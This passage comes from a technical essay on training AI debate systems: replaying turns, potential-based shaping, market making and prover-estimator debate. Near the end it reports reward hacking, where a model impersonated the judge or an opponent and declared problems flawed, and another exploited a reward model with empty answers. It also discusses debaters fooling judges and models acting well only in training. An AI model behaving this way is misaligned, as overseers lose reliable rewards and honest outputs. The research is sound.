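In a debate with one solution and one critique, about half of each batch trained the proposer and half trained the critic. A single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both roles. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the validation problems on its own. The debating model's accuracy started slightly below the judge's and soon passed it.

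Averaging eight votes helps more with the critique than with the solution. The critique is the last turn in this format, so the judge's inconsistency is the only noise in its reward. If each vote goes to the critic with probability 0.4, the average of eight votes has a standard deviation of about 0.17. A solution is harder to assess because its reward also depends on the critique it meets, and each sampled solution meets only one. In the invented example, the proposer's expected reward is 0.1 if the critic happens to name line 7 and 0.6 if it doesn't, and extra votes on the same debate can't remove that difference. This matters because Kenton and colleagues want to keep only the solution when the model is deployed, discarding the critique and any rebuttal.

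They compared debate with a model that the same judge rewarded without any critic, and with a model rewarded according to the known correct answers:

| Training | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues care more about what happened after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With a critic, the judge's performance stayed stable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. This stability may matter more than the two points, since a developer without correct answers to check against can't tell when to stop training.

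The evidence has some gaps. The debate figure pools four runs with different word limits and prompts, the figure for the judge alone pools three runs, and the figure for known answers comes from one run. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same question as independent. Debate also took longer to reach its peak. Its learning rate was four times lower to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solutions.

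None of their comparisons isolates the effect of replaying one turn. They varied the judge's strength, the number of turns, the prompts, the word limits and the amount of data, but reported no debate run in which every turn received the final verdict. The model trained without a critic can't serve as that comparison, because it wrote only one turn and had no credit to divide. Wells and colleagues did give every turn the final verdict, but their experiments can't serve as the comparison either, because they used different models, easier problems and tighter limits on reasoning.

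A direct test would compare two training runs with the same model, judge, problems and number of generated words, one using separate debates and the other using replays from one turn. Researchers would measure how quickly the critic learned to name real errors and how accurate the final solutions were. Until someone runs this test, the case for replaying rests on the mathematics.

### Why the average update stays the same

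Training only one turn per debate may seem to discard most of the information. For a plain policy gradient, it changes only the size of the average update. Let $g_t$ be the contribution of turn $t$ in a debate of $T$ turns:

$$g_t = \mathbb{E}\big[A(s_t, a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\big], \qquad g = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t$$

The advantage $A$ uses the reward of whichever debater writes turn $t$, and $g$ is the full update. The trainer writes the earlier turns with the current model, so each possible transcript $s_t$ comes up as often as it would in an ordinary debate. The replays then give an unbiased estimate of $g_t$. Each turn has a probability of $1/T$ of being the one chosen, so the average update is

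$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{T}\, g_t = \frac{g}{T}$$

The update has the same direction, but its length is divided by $T$, which a higher learning rate can undo. If the trainer subtracts the average over all $n$ responses, including each one in its own baseline, the update is also multiplied by $(n-1)/n$, which is 7/8 for eight responses.

Giving every turn the final verdict also produces $g$ on average, so a critic can't learn anything from replays that it wouldn't eventually learn from the final verdict. But replays can reduce the number of debates needed, by removing noise from the earlier turns and from turns that don't matter.

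This result depends on choosing each turn equally often. In a debate with a rebuttal, the proposer writes two of the three turns and so receives two-thirds of the training. A trainer who wants only good solutions might choose the first turn more often than the others. If the proposer and critic had separate weights, this would only slow the critic's training, but when they share a model, it changes the direction of the combined update.

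The result can also fail when the training method does more than subtract an average. In the example with eight critiques, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation turns +0.375 and −0.125 into about +1.73 and −0.58. If two of eight closing statements win with probability 0.52 and the other six with 0.50, their advantages are tiny, but the division also turns them into about +1.73 and −0.58. It therefore discards the evidence from the replay that the closing hardly matters. Kenton and colleagues describe their algorithm only as proprietary, so it isn't clear how closely the calculation above fits their training.

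### What the branches cost

The compute needed for replaying depends mostly on whether the trainer branches again within each branch. For example, a debate might have four turns, with eight alternatives at any turn the trainer replays.

| Method | Turns written | Debates judged | Turns trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate debates | 32 | 8 | 32 |
| Replay from one random turn | 21.5 on average | 8 | 8 |
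| Replay from every turn of one debate | 83 | 32 | 32 |
| Full tree, branching at every turn | 4,680 | 4,096 | 4,680 |

The full tree has $8^4$ finished debates, and a fifth turn would multiply that number by eight. Arnesen and colleagues kept their trees small by sampling only two alternatives, branching only for one debater and stopping after two rounds. Each tree contained nine turns and four verdicts. A third round would have doubled the verdicts to eight, and ten rounds would have required 1,024.

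Replaying from a single turn avoids this growth because each alternative continues along one path. With $n$ alternatives, the average number of turns written is

$$\frac{T-1}{2} + \frac{n(T+1)}{2}$$

This number of turns grows in proportion to the length of the debate. It is smaller than the $nT$ turns of separate debates because the alternatives share their opening turns. But separate debates train all their turns, 32 in the example, while the replay trains only eight. The eight cleaner signals are worth more than the 32 noisy ones only if the replay removes enough noise, and neither debate study measured how much it removes.

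Replaying one random turn in each of four debates requires generating 86 turns, about as many as the 83 needed to replay every turn of one debate, but it covers four questions instead of one. That probably gives the model more varied practice. Chen and colleagues also point out that dividing eight continuations among five turns leaves fewer than two per turn, which is too few to compare, whereas a trainer who picks one turn can use all eight on it.

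Long debates still require a lot of computation with any of these methods. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of training for groups of language models, describes the main limitation of replaying individual messages as computation that grows with both the length of the transcript and the number of messages. In the experiments by Kazemnejad and colleagues, where a single model replayed its own reasoning, each training step took up to twice as long for a model with 7 billion parameters and up to five times as long for one with 1.1 billion. Debates also require running the judge. With eight votes on each of eight debates, one update to one turn requires 64 judgements.

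### Worth against the present opponent

A replay measures how good a turn is if the current debaters finish the debate. The honesty argument concerns optimal play, which can be very different from how these debaters play.

Suppose the critic could point to a deep flaw in the solution that the judge will accept only after a careful explanation in the closing statement. The present critic manages that explanation one time in ten. It wins with probability 0.95 when it does and 0.35 when it doesn't, so the critique is worth

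$$0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.35 = 0.41$$

An ordinary critique that misses the error is worth 0.40, and the deep critique is worth 0.41, so the replay correctly shows that the deep critique hardly helps this critic today. It would be the best option if the critic could reliably write the closing statement that should follow it. But training gives little reward for the deep critique until the critic can write that closing, and the critic gets little practice at the closing until it uses the deep critique. Sampling more continuations would make the 0.41 estimate more precise but would not solve this problem.

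The opposite error can happen when the present proposer can't answer a false objection. Replays will correctly give the objection a high value because it wins, and training will reinforce it until the proposer learns a reply. If the judge would accept the objection whatever the proposer wrote, replays will reinforce it more efficiently than noisier methods would.

The estimates also go out of date as the opponent changes during training. Kenton and colleagues tested proposers and critics from different stages of training against each other. Later proposers did better against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against a fixed proposer for roughly the first quarter. During that time, the same critique could be worth less from one stage to the next. Kenton and colleagues sampled new debates from the current model at each step, so their estimates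 kept up with the opponent. Arnesen and colleagues reused the first iteration's pairs in the second, so about half of their final training data reflected how well a turn had worked against an earlier, weaker debater.

A trainer could try to get closer to optimal play by sampling eight closing statements after each critique and keeping the best. The critic would then find the careful explanation about 57% of the time, and the deep critique would be worth 0.69 instead of 0.41. But the trainer would have to sample the proposer's rebuttals the same way, or the critic would get credit for beating an opponent that had fewer attempts. The estimates would also be for stronger debaters than the ones in training, so the proof that the average update is unbiased would no longer apply.

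## The case for having the judge score every turn

Finding the turn that mattered by replay takes extra debates, but the judge's reactions may already show which turn it was. In the four-turn debate, the judge's confidence in the critic rose from 0.3 to 0.8 when the critic named line 7, and no other turn changed it as much. If the trainer rewards the critic for that rise, the critic learns from a single debate that its refutation worked, even if the closing statement is bluster.

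Scoring every turn also takes fairly little compute. Eight ordinary debates produce 32 turns to train on, as many as replaying every turn of one debate, but the debaters write only 32 turns instead of 83. The judge does 32 readings with either method, but many of the transcripts are shorter when it scores every turn.

The advantage of scoring every turn over using a shared verdict grows with the length of the debate, because the change in the judge's confidence across one turn depends only on the readings just before and after it.

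Whether such payments preserve the argument for honesty depends on what the judge scores and on how the scores enter the reward.

### Marks, opinions and forecasts

A trainer could ask the judge to score each turn against written criteria, perhaps out of ten for accuracy and relevance. A good turn can then earn a high score even in a losing debate. But the scores are a second source of reward, and a debater may find it easier to earn high scores than to win the verdict.

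The trainer could instead ask the judge after every turn which debater is more likely to be right, and reward the change in the judge's confidence. The last column of the table for the four-turn debate shows these rewards.

The trainer should reward the critic for changes in the judge's confidence rather than for the confidence itself. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* draws this distinction for robot control, where one kind of reward is the current score and the other is the improvement in that score. Suppose the judge's confidence in the critic goes 0.3, 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 over the four turns of a debate the critic loses, and 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.9 over the turns of a debate it wins. Rewarding the confidence after every turn gives the critic a total of 2.3 for the loss and 2.0 for the win. If both debates started at 0.5, rewarding the changes gives it −0.1 for the loss and +0.4 for the win.

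A third option is to train a separate model to predict the final verdict from an unfinished transcript. The trainer can make examples from every finished debate by cutting the transcript after any turn and labeling the unfinished version with the final verdict. Reinforcement learning researchers usually call such a model a value function or a critic, but "critic" is confusing in the context of debate, so "verdict predictor" is a clearer name.

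The predictor estimates something different from the judge's confidence. After reading the false solution, the judge gives the critic a 0.3 chance of being right. A predictor trained on many debates may take into account that critics often find errors in solutions like this one. In the earlier invented example, where the critic names line 7 half the time, a good predictor would output 0.70 at this point.

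### Extra rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when a trainer can add rewards along the way without changing which policy is best. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. Then, whenever the learner moves from $s$ to the next state $s'$, add the reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

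Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. This is **potential-based shaping**. The potential can be any function of the state, including a bad guess.

To see why it works, add up the extra rewards over an episode of $T$ steps, discounting each one in the usual way:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

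Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the trainer sets the potential of every finished episode to zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The learner can't influence the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change.

In a debate, $\Phi$ can be the judge's confidence in the critic. A debate has few turns, so there is no need to discount and $\gamma$ can be 1. The critic still receives the verdict of 0.9 at the end. Since the finished debate has potential zero, the last turn also brings a shaping reward of $0 - 0.6$, and the two together make +0.3. That is exactly the last change in the table. Paying the critic for all four changes is therefore the same as paying it the verdict and adding potential-based shaping:

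$$-0.2 + 0.5 - 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.4 = 0.9 - 0.5$$

However, the rewards for changes in confidence must use the same discount as the rest of training. If a trainer rewards plain changes in confidence but discounts later rewards with $\gamma = 0.9$, the intermediate confidences no longer cancel, and a discounted tenth of each stays in the total. The critic then gains a little from being ahead early, whatever the verdict.

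Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. According to their abstract, any added reward that does not come from a potential may lead to a worse policy unless one assumes more about the environment. They traced some well-known failures of reward design to such rewards. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens the converse by showing that certain kinds of knowledge about the environment still don't allow any other additive reward. These results count against simply adding quality marks to the verdict. The marks might do no harm in a particular debate, but the trainer would have to show that separately.

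A trainer can still use quality marks safely by subtracting them at the end. The trainer defines the potential as the critic's total marks so far and sets it to zero when the debate finishes. The critic then receives each mark during the debate and loses the whole sum on the last turn, so only the verdict counts toward its total reward.

### From one learner to two

The 1999 result covers only a single learner, and a debate has two. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) proves that shaping also leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) prove a similar result for general-sum games, in which one player's gain need not be the other's loss.

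The argument for a debate is short. Write $J_c(\pi, \mu)$ for the critic's expected verdict when it plays $\pi$ and the proposer plays $\mu$. Shaping changes this to

$$J'_c(\pi, \mu) = J_c(\pi, \mu) - \Phi(s_0)$$

and shifts the proposer's reward by a constant too. If neither debater could gain by switching strategy before, neither can gain now. So the changes in judge confidence escape the main objection to turn rewards. If honest play is an equilibrium of the original game, it is still one after shaping, and shaping does not turn a dishonest strategy into an equilibrium. The result does not settle which equilibrium training will reach, or whether it will reach any.

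The judge may also be learning during training, so its confidence in the same transcript can change from week to week. Earlier proofs had assumed fixed potentials, but *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) extended the method to potentials that change over time. The trainer should ask for the judge's confidence once after each turn and use that number as both the end of one change and the start of the next. If the judge is asked twice and gives slightly different answers, the middle terms don't quite cancel when the changes are added up.

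### The score as a baseline

The trainer still has to decide which changes to credit to which turn. A policy gradient needs only the rewards that come after a turn, because the turn can't have affected the earlier ones. Write $R$ for the verdict and let the last reading be the verdict itself. The reward still to come when the critic writes turn $t$ is then

$$\sum_{k \ge t} \big[\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big] = R - \Phi(s_t)$$

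The credit for a turn is the final verdict minus the judge's confidence just before that turn, which serves as a baseline. This confidence can't depend on what the debater is about to write, so subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged.

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora found a matching result for methods that learn a value for every action. A learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner that has no shaping rewards but whose initial values include the potential. Shaping therefore gives the learner a head start towards the same goal. Devlin and Kudenko showed that this equivalence also holds with several learners.

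For the four-turn debate, the possible rewards look like this, with each turn scored from the side of the debater who wrote it:

| Turn | Verdict minus 0.5 | Verdict minus confidence before the turn | The turn's own change only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: proposer's false solution | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| 2: critic names line 7 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| 3: proposer's rebuttal | −0.4 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| 4: critic's closing statement | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

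The middle column looks sensible because the refutation gets twice as much credit as the closing statement, and the rebuttal is penalized much less than the false solution. But the average update is the same as the final verdict would have produced, so the gain must come from lower noise, and using the judge's confidence does not always reduce noise.

At the critic's turn 2 in the invented example, the verdict averages 0.85 after a refutation and 0.55 after a miss. Subtracting the ideal baseline of 0.70 leaves +0.15 and −0.15, with a mean square of 0.0225. Subtracting a flat baseline of 0.5 leaves +0.35 and +0.05, with a mean square of 0.0625. Subtracting the judge's confidence of 0.3 leaves +0.55 and +0.25, with a mean square of about 0.18. At this turn, the judge's confidence makes the update noisier than the flat baseline does, because the false solution had misled the judge.

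A simple repair is to work out from past debates what the verdict usually was when the judge had said 0.3 at that stage. If it was usually about 0.7, the trainer subtracts 0.7 instead of 0.3. The judge's scores can be wrong and still be useful in this way, as long as they vary with the eventual verdict. A curve fitted to map these scores to verdicts is already a primitive verdict predictor.

With a good baseline, filler after the refutation gets hardly any credit. Once the critic has named line 7, the expected verdict is 0.85, so a closing statement that makes no difference receives about zero on average. A replay would give the same result, but it would need the eight closings. Filler before the refutation is harder to deal with. A dull opening remark by the critic would still gain or lose credit depending on whether the critic later found the error, because the baseline can't predict that.

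### Paying a turn only for its own change

Rewarding each turn only for the change it caused, as in the last column of the table, would remove that later noise. This is the most natural reading of "pay for the jump", but it loses the guarantee when the score is the judge's confidence.

The proposer's false solution receives +0.2 because it raised the judge's confidence in the proposer before the judge read the critique. The rebuttal adds another +0.2, so the proposer receives 0.4 from a debate it lost. A proposer with a correct solution might instead lower the judge's confidence in the critic from 0.5 to 0.2. The critic finds nothing to say, and the rebuttal lowers that confidence to 0.15. This proposer wins with a final verdict of 0.85 in its favour but receives only 0.35. Training the proposer on the changes made by its own turns would therefore favour the false solution.

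The algebra shows what went missing. If $C$ is the set of the critic's turns, the critic's own changes add up to

$$\sum_{t \in C} \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = R - \Phi(s_0) - \sum_{t \notin C} \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big]$$

The last sum contains the changes in the judge's score during the proposer's turns. In the shaped game, the critic loses reward when the proposer moves the score back in its own favor, but here it doesn't. The critic can even gain by letting the proposer recover, because it can then earn more reward by reversing that recovery. The game is also no longer zero-sum. In the four-turn debate, the critic receives 0.8 and the proposer 0.4, while proper shaping would give them +0.4 and −0.4.

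The same payment rule works perfectly if the score is the exact expected verdict $V$. A turn by a debater simply adds text to the transcript, so the expected verdict after turn $a_t$ is what the earlier sections called $Q(s_t, a_t)$. The turn's own change is then

$$V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t) = A(s_t, a_t)$$

This is the advantage, without noise from later turns. If the predictions were, for example, 0.5 before the debate and 0.70 after the false solution, the proposer would receive −0.2 for that solution instead of the +0.2 it got from the judge's opinion. The critic would receive +0.15 for naming line 7, the advantage calculated at the start. No other arrangement gives the value of a turn so directly from one debate.

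A real predictor is never exact, and its mistakes go straight into the update. Trainers usually compromise by counting the turn's own change in full and later changes with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \lambda^k \big[\Phi(s_{t+k+1}) - \Phi(s_{t+k})\big]$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this is the verdict minus the baseline, which is safe however bad the scores are. With $\lambda = 0$, it is the turn's own change, which has the least noise but relies fully on the scores. Values in between can still give badly wrong credit. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and the judge's confidences from the table, the false solution is penalized by only about 0.04, although it made the proposer lose the debate.

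A trainer should therefore check the predictor before lowering $\lambda$. *From Reasoning to Agentic* treats both value predictors and judges as stand-ins for credit until someone has calibrated them against what happens when the episode continues. To do this, the trainer can take a few dozen unfinished debates, have the debaters complete each one several times, and compare each debate's average verdict with the prediction. The trainer should repeat the check as the debaters improve.

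### A market in what the judge will think

Some proposed versions of debate build intermediate beliefs into the rules, so they do not have to preserve the original game. For example, Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) replaces the two debaters with a market maker model, which predicts what a person will think at the end of the procedure, and a trader model, which writes arguments to change that prediction.

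For a yes-or-no question, training goes like this:

1. The market maker states the probability $p_t$ that the person will end up answering yes.
2. The trader writes an argument intended to move the prediction as far as possible in either direction.
3. The market maker reads the argument and makes a new prediction, $p_{t+1}$.
4. They repeat this until the predictions settle or they reach a limit, and then the person reads all the arguments and gives a final probability, $p^*$.

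The market maker's loss at each step depends on how far $p_t$ was from $p^*$. The trader's reward at each step depends on how far its argument moved the price. With the absolute difference as the measure, that reward is

$$|p_{t+1} - p_t|$$

The name comes from how someone could profit from a prediction market by influencing the event being bet on. A share that pays \$1 for a yes costs $p$ dollars. If an action raises the true probability from $p$ to $p'$, each dollar spent on yes shares beforehand has an expected profit of $(p'-p)/p$. Moving the probability from 0.3 to 0.8 would earn about \$1.67 per dollar spent. Hubinger reasons that if no available argument can move the price any more, the price already reflects what the person would think after hearing all the arguments. After training, the developer deploys the market maker and discards the trader.

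This rewards each argument only for the change it causes, but measures that change in a forecast of the person's final opinion. Suppose the trader defends the false solution with a slick remark that would briefly impress the person. If the market maker has learned that a later argument usually exposes such remarks, it hardly moves its prediction, and the trader gets little reward. An argument that names line 7 moves the prediction and withstands later arguments. Hubinger also suggests letting the trader question earlier versions of itself and inspect their internal workings, so that it can expose its own lies at the next step.

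The rule works only if the trader is myopic, meaning it cares only about the present step. Suppose it has three pieces of evidence that would move the price from 0.5 to 0.7, then to 0.4 and then to 0.8 if released one at a time. Releasing them separately earns the trader 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, for a total of 0.9, while releasing them together earns it only 0.3. A trader that plans ahead would therefore release them slowly. Paul Christiano had rejected a similar scheme by Katja Grace, which pays a liar for changing the listener's mind, because the liar would split its information into tiny pieces.

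Hubinger sees the need for myopia as an advantage. Ordinary debate also needs debaters that don't plan beyond the current debate, since otherwise they might behave well in training in order to do something else after deployment. He argues that checking whether a model plans over several steps at all is easier than checking whether its plans stop at the end of a debate. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), which presents market making as a framework for groups of language models, also describes per-step trading as a key advantage. This safety argument for turn rewards is unrelated to noise, and it depends on someone developing a reliable test for planning.

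A commenter on Hubinger's post objects that market making gives up some of the power of debate. A debate judge only has to decide which side has the better argument, so a short debate can stand in for an enormous tree of possible arguments. In market making, the person has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments shown, without trusting whoever wrote them. Hubinger presented market making as a proposal that still needed experiments.

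### Paying for errors in an opponent's estimates

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) ties rewards to beliefs for a different reason. In some debates, a dishonest debater can split a false claim into many smaller ones so that both sides know there is a mistake somewhere but neither can find it. The paper's example is a false claim that a large number is prime. A fast test can show that it isn't, but the dishonest debater says that it has no factors in this range, none in the next, and so on. To refute this, the opponent would have to factor the number, which may be practically impossible. A judge who demands a specific refutation will then rule for the dishonest debater.

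In their protocol, the prover answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The estimator doesn't have to find the mistake. It only gives probabilities that the subclaims are true, and the prover has to show that those probabilities are wrong:

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes. A trusted random process draws an answer with that probability, and the prover gets a small initial reward if the draw matches its own answer.
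2. The prover says whether the current estimate is too low ($a_k = 1$), about right ($a_k = 0$) or too high ($a_k = -1$), and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. The random process draws a set of true and false subclaims from them, and a fixed rule works out whether the main claim would then hold.
4. The prover receives a reward for any inconsistency it predicted, and then picks one subclaim for the next round.
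5. In the last round, human judgement replaces the random draw.

The rounds count down from $k = d$ to $k = 0$. Let $\hat p_k$ be the estimator's probability for the current claim, and let $m_k$ be 1 if the claim holds according to the draw, or according to the human in the last round, and 0 otherwise. The prover's reward is

$$r_k = r^k\, a_k\,(m_k - \hat p_k)$$

and the estimator receives $-r_k$. The initial reward is $r^{d+1}$. Since $r$ is below 1, the stakes grow by a factor of $1/r$ in every round.

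The size of $r$ depends on how fragile the argument is. An argument is $\rho$-stable if its conclusion has at most a $\rho\varepsilon$ chance of changing when each subclaim has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most published studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho = 4$. The protocol sets $r = 1/\rho$, so here $r = 1/4$.

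Suppose this claim is true, the debate has $d = 1$, and the estimator dishonestly gives the claim a probability of only 0.2. The prover says this is too low and lists the studies. The estimator can tell the truth about them, which makes the main claim certain, and lose $\tfrac14 \times (1 - 0.2) = 0.2$. Or it can stay consistent by giving each favourable study a probability of 0.8 and arranging the errors to occur together. It loses nothing in that round, but the prover then picks one of those studies, the human confirms it, and the estimator loses $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$, the same as if it had told the truth about the studies.

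Honesty is the better strategy here only because the stakes grow from round to round. An honest estimator would give the claim a probability of 1 and lose only the initial reward of 1/16, or 0.0625, while the dishonest one loses about 0.21 in all. If every round had the same stakes, the honest estimator would lose 1, while one that lied and then spread its doubts across the studies would lose only 0.4.

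When the prover lies, the estimator can assign probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. If one of $q$ ranges contains a factor and nobody knows which, it gives each range a $1/q$ chance of containing one. The prover can't identify where this estimate is badly wrong, so it can't gain much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with somewhat more computation than the prover can always keep such gains small on average.

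These rewards are not potential-based shaping, because the intermediate beliefs don't cancel. The proof of honesty already covers the game with the round rewards, so they need no separate guarantee. A trainer would still have to decide how to credit each turn. For example, the prover's choice of a subclaim should get credit for the rewards in all the later rounds it leads to, not just for the next reward.

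The payoff rule also addresses rare refutations. In ordinary recursive debate, a critic that guesses which of $q$ subclaims is false at each of $d$ levels catches a single hidden flaw once in $q^d$ debates. In prover-estimator debate, the number of debates needed before a training signal appears should grow as $\rho^d$. With 99 subclaims per level, two levels and $\rho = 4$, these figures are 9,801 and 16, ignoring constant factors. But the proof allows the estimator's computation to grow as $2^{3q}$, which is infeasible for 99 subclaims. With only a handful of subclaims, the computation is manageable, but the reduction in debates is smaller. The protocol also doesn't help with true arguments that fail if any one step is wrong, such as many mathematical proofs, because it rejects them to be safe. The 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in how the original main theorem defined stability.

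*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a protocol for the same class of problems that doesn't reward debaters in every round. One debater breaks down the claim and says which subclaims are true. The other either shows that the argument is too fragile, which wins at once, or samples a subclaim to examine next. A human judges only the last subclaim. The second debater catches a false claim with probability at least $1/\rho^d$, again 1/16 in the example, and repeating the debate makes detection nearly certain. Honest play is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. Prover-estimator debate guarantees good results only if the prover settles on a strategy and the estimator then finds the best reply to it. So the theory no longer gives a strong reason to prefer rewards in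 every round.

Practical evidence is scarce. No published debate-training run seems to compare turn scores with the final verdict alone while keeping everything else the same. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models on prover-estimator debate, but the training did not produce truthful reasoning. Their comparison with ordinary debate also changed both the rules and the rewards.

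Without any new training, researchers could ask the judge for its confidence before each turn of finished debates and measure how well this predicts the verdict. If the correlation at some turn is $c$, a fitted baseline removes a share $c^2$ of the variance in the verdict. At a correlation of 0.9, the baseline would remove 81% of the variance, and training might need far fewer debates. At 0.3, it would remove only 9%, which may not be worth the extra readings.

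## The case against scoring every turn

Scoring each turn straight away may reward a temporary lead, like Bali's in the holiday debate, because the judge has not yet heard the opponent's reply. Each score also gives debaters another chance to benefit from fooling the judge.

Potential-based shaping avoids rewarding temporary leads because its extra rewards cancel out by the end of the debate. Other natural ways of scoring turns lack this property and can favour the wrong debater or turn.

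### Reward for a lead that does not last

Suppose the trainer adds up the judge's confidence in a debater after every turn. Two debaters in separate debates might earn the following:

| Debater | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a false claim that survives until turn 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.5 | Loses |
| Makes a true argument that convinces only at turn 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 | Wins |

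The loser earns more than the winner because the judge believed it for three turns out of four.

The trainer could give the verdict extra weight $w$. The totals would then become $2.5 + 0.1w$ and $1.8 + 0.9w$, and the winner would have the higher total once $w$ exceeds 0.875. But the necessary weight depends on how long the false claim survives. In a ten-turn debate with the same pattern, the totals before any extra weight are 7.3 and 3.6, so $w$ must exceed about 4.6.

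Summing scores across turns gives the opponent a reason to refute a false claim early instead of saving the point for its closing statement, because it loses reward for every turn the claim stands. But an honest debater with a long argument also loses reward on every turn it needs to explain itself.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, saw a related failure when they trained single models to solve mathematics problems. They scored each step of a solution with a process reward model trained on human judgements of whether steps were correct. When they credited each step with the sum of the scores from that point on, training collapsed at about training step 25. In one solution they analysed, the opening steps only planned the work and scored well, while several later steps contained errors and scored badly. The update made planning more likely and solving less likely, and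 the model learned to plan without solving anything. By training step 80, its average score on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training.

A second run that used the sum also rewarded correct final answers on a tenth of the problems, but it collapsed at the same point.

Cheng and colleagues then based the credit on the lowest step score. Training stayed stable for more than 200 training steps, and the best saved model averaged 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for a model rewarded only for correct final answers. Adding up the scores was therefore a large part of the problem. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the same bias, in which a few high-scoring steps can make up for incorrect ones.

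At about step 270, however, the model began to exploit the reward in a different way, answering with irrelevant phrases such as "Thank you" or with nothing at all. The reward model scored these answers highly because it treated them as the beginning of a solution, and nothing in them showed that the rest would never come. A judge scoring an unfinished debate likewise can't tell what will follow. Rewarding correct final answers on a tenth of the problems, in combination with the lowest-score rule, kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%.

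Using the lowest score would not work as well in a debate, where an honest debater may start far behind. A debater who rises from 0.2 to 0.9 and wins would earn 0.2, less than the 0.3 earned by one who slips from 0.4 to 0.3 and loses.

### A useful question that loses credit

Rewarding each turn only for how much it changes the judge's confidence avoids repeatedly rewarding the same lead, but it scores preparation for later turns as a mistake.

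Suppose the judge's confidence in the critic is 0.3 after the proposer's false solution. The critic could make a showy claim, such as that the whole approach is invalid, or it could ask whether the rule used in line 7 also holds for negative numbers. The judge takes the question as a sign that the critic has found nothing, until the proposer tries to answer it and exposes the error.

| Critic's turn | Its own change | Change on the next turn | Judge's confidence afterwards |
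|---|---|---|---|
| Showy claim | +0.2 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Preparatory question | −0.1 | +0.6 | 0.8 |

The question leads to a much better result, but training on each turn's change in confidence would reward the showy claim more. In this example, the critic never receives the +0.6, because the confidence rises during the proposer's turn. If the critic had instead exposed the error in a follow-up, the follow-up would have received the +0.6, but the question would still have received −0.1.

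Giving some weight to later changes can correct the order. With the weight $\lambda$ from the previous section, and $m$ turns between the critic's move and its consequence, the question receives $-0.1 + 0.6\lambda^m$ and the showy claim receives $0.2 - 0.3\lambda^m$. The question comes out ahead when

$$\lambda^m > \tfrac13$$

Any $\lambda$ above 0.33 is enough if the consequence comes on the next turn, but $\lambda$ must exceed 0.69 if it takes three turns. The longer the preparation, the more the trainer must rely on the noisy final verdict.

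An accurate verdict predictor would solve the problem by raising its estimate of the critic's chances as soon as the critic asks the question. But it can learn to do this only from debates in which critics asked such questions and followed them up, and there are none when a critic first tries a new line of questioning. With a low $\lambda$, training may discourage the question before the predictor has been trained on enough examples to estimate its value accurately.

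### Scoring a solution before anyone criticises it

Kenton and colleagues have in effect already tested rewarding the proposer's opening solution by how much it changes the judge's opinion. Their model without a critic received the judge's opinion of its unchallenged solution as its reward. If the judge always starts at 0.5, the change is that opinion minus 0.5, and subtracting a constant does not alter what the model learns to prefer.

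That model learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The model also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. Over the same period, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

When the judge ruled after a critique, the proposer did not develop the same tricks, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Scoring the solution before the critique would remove this protection from the turn that matters most. Kenton and colleagues did not score turns separately, so nobody has confirmed this directly.

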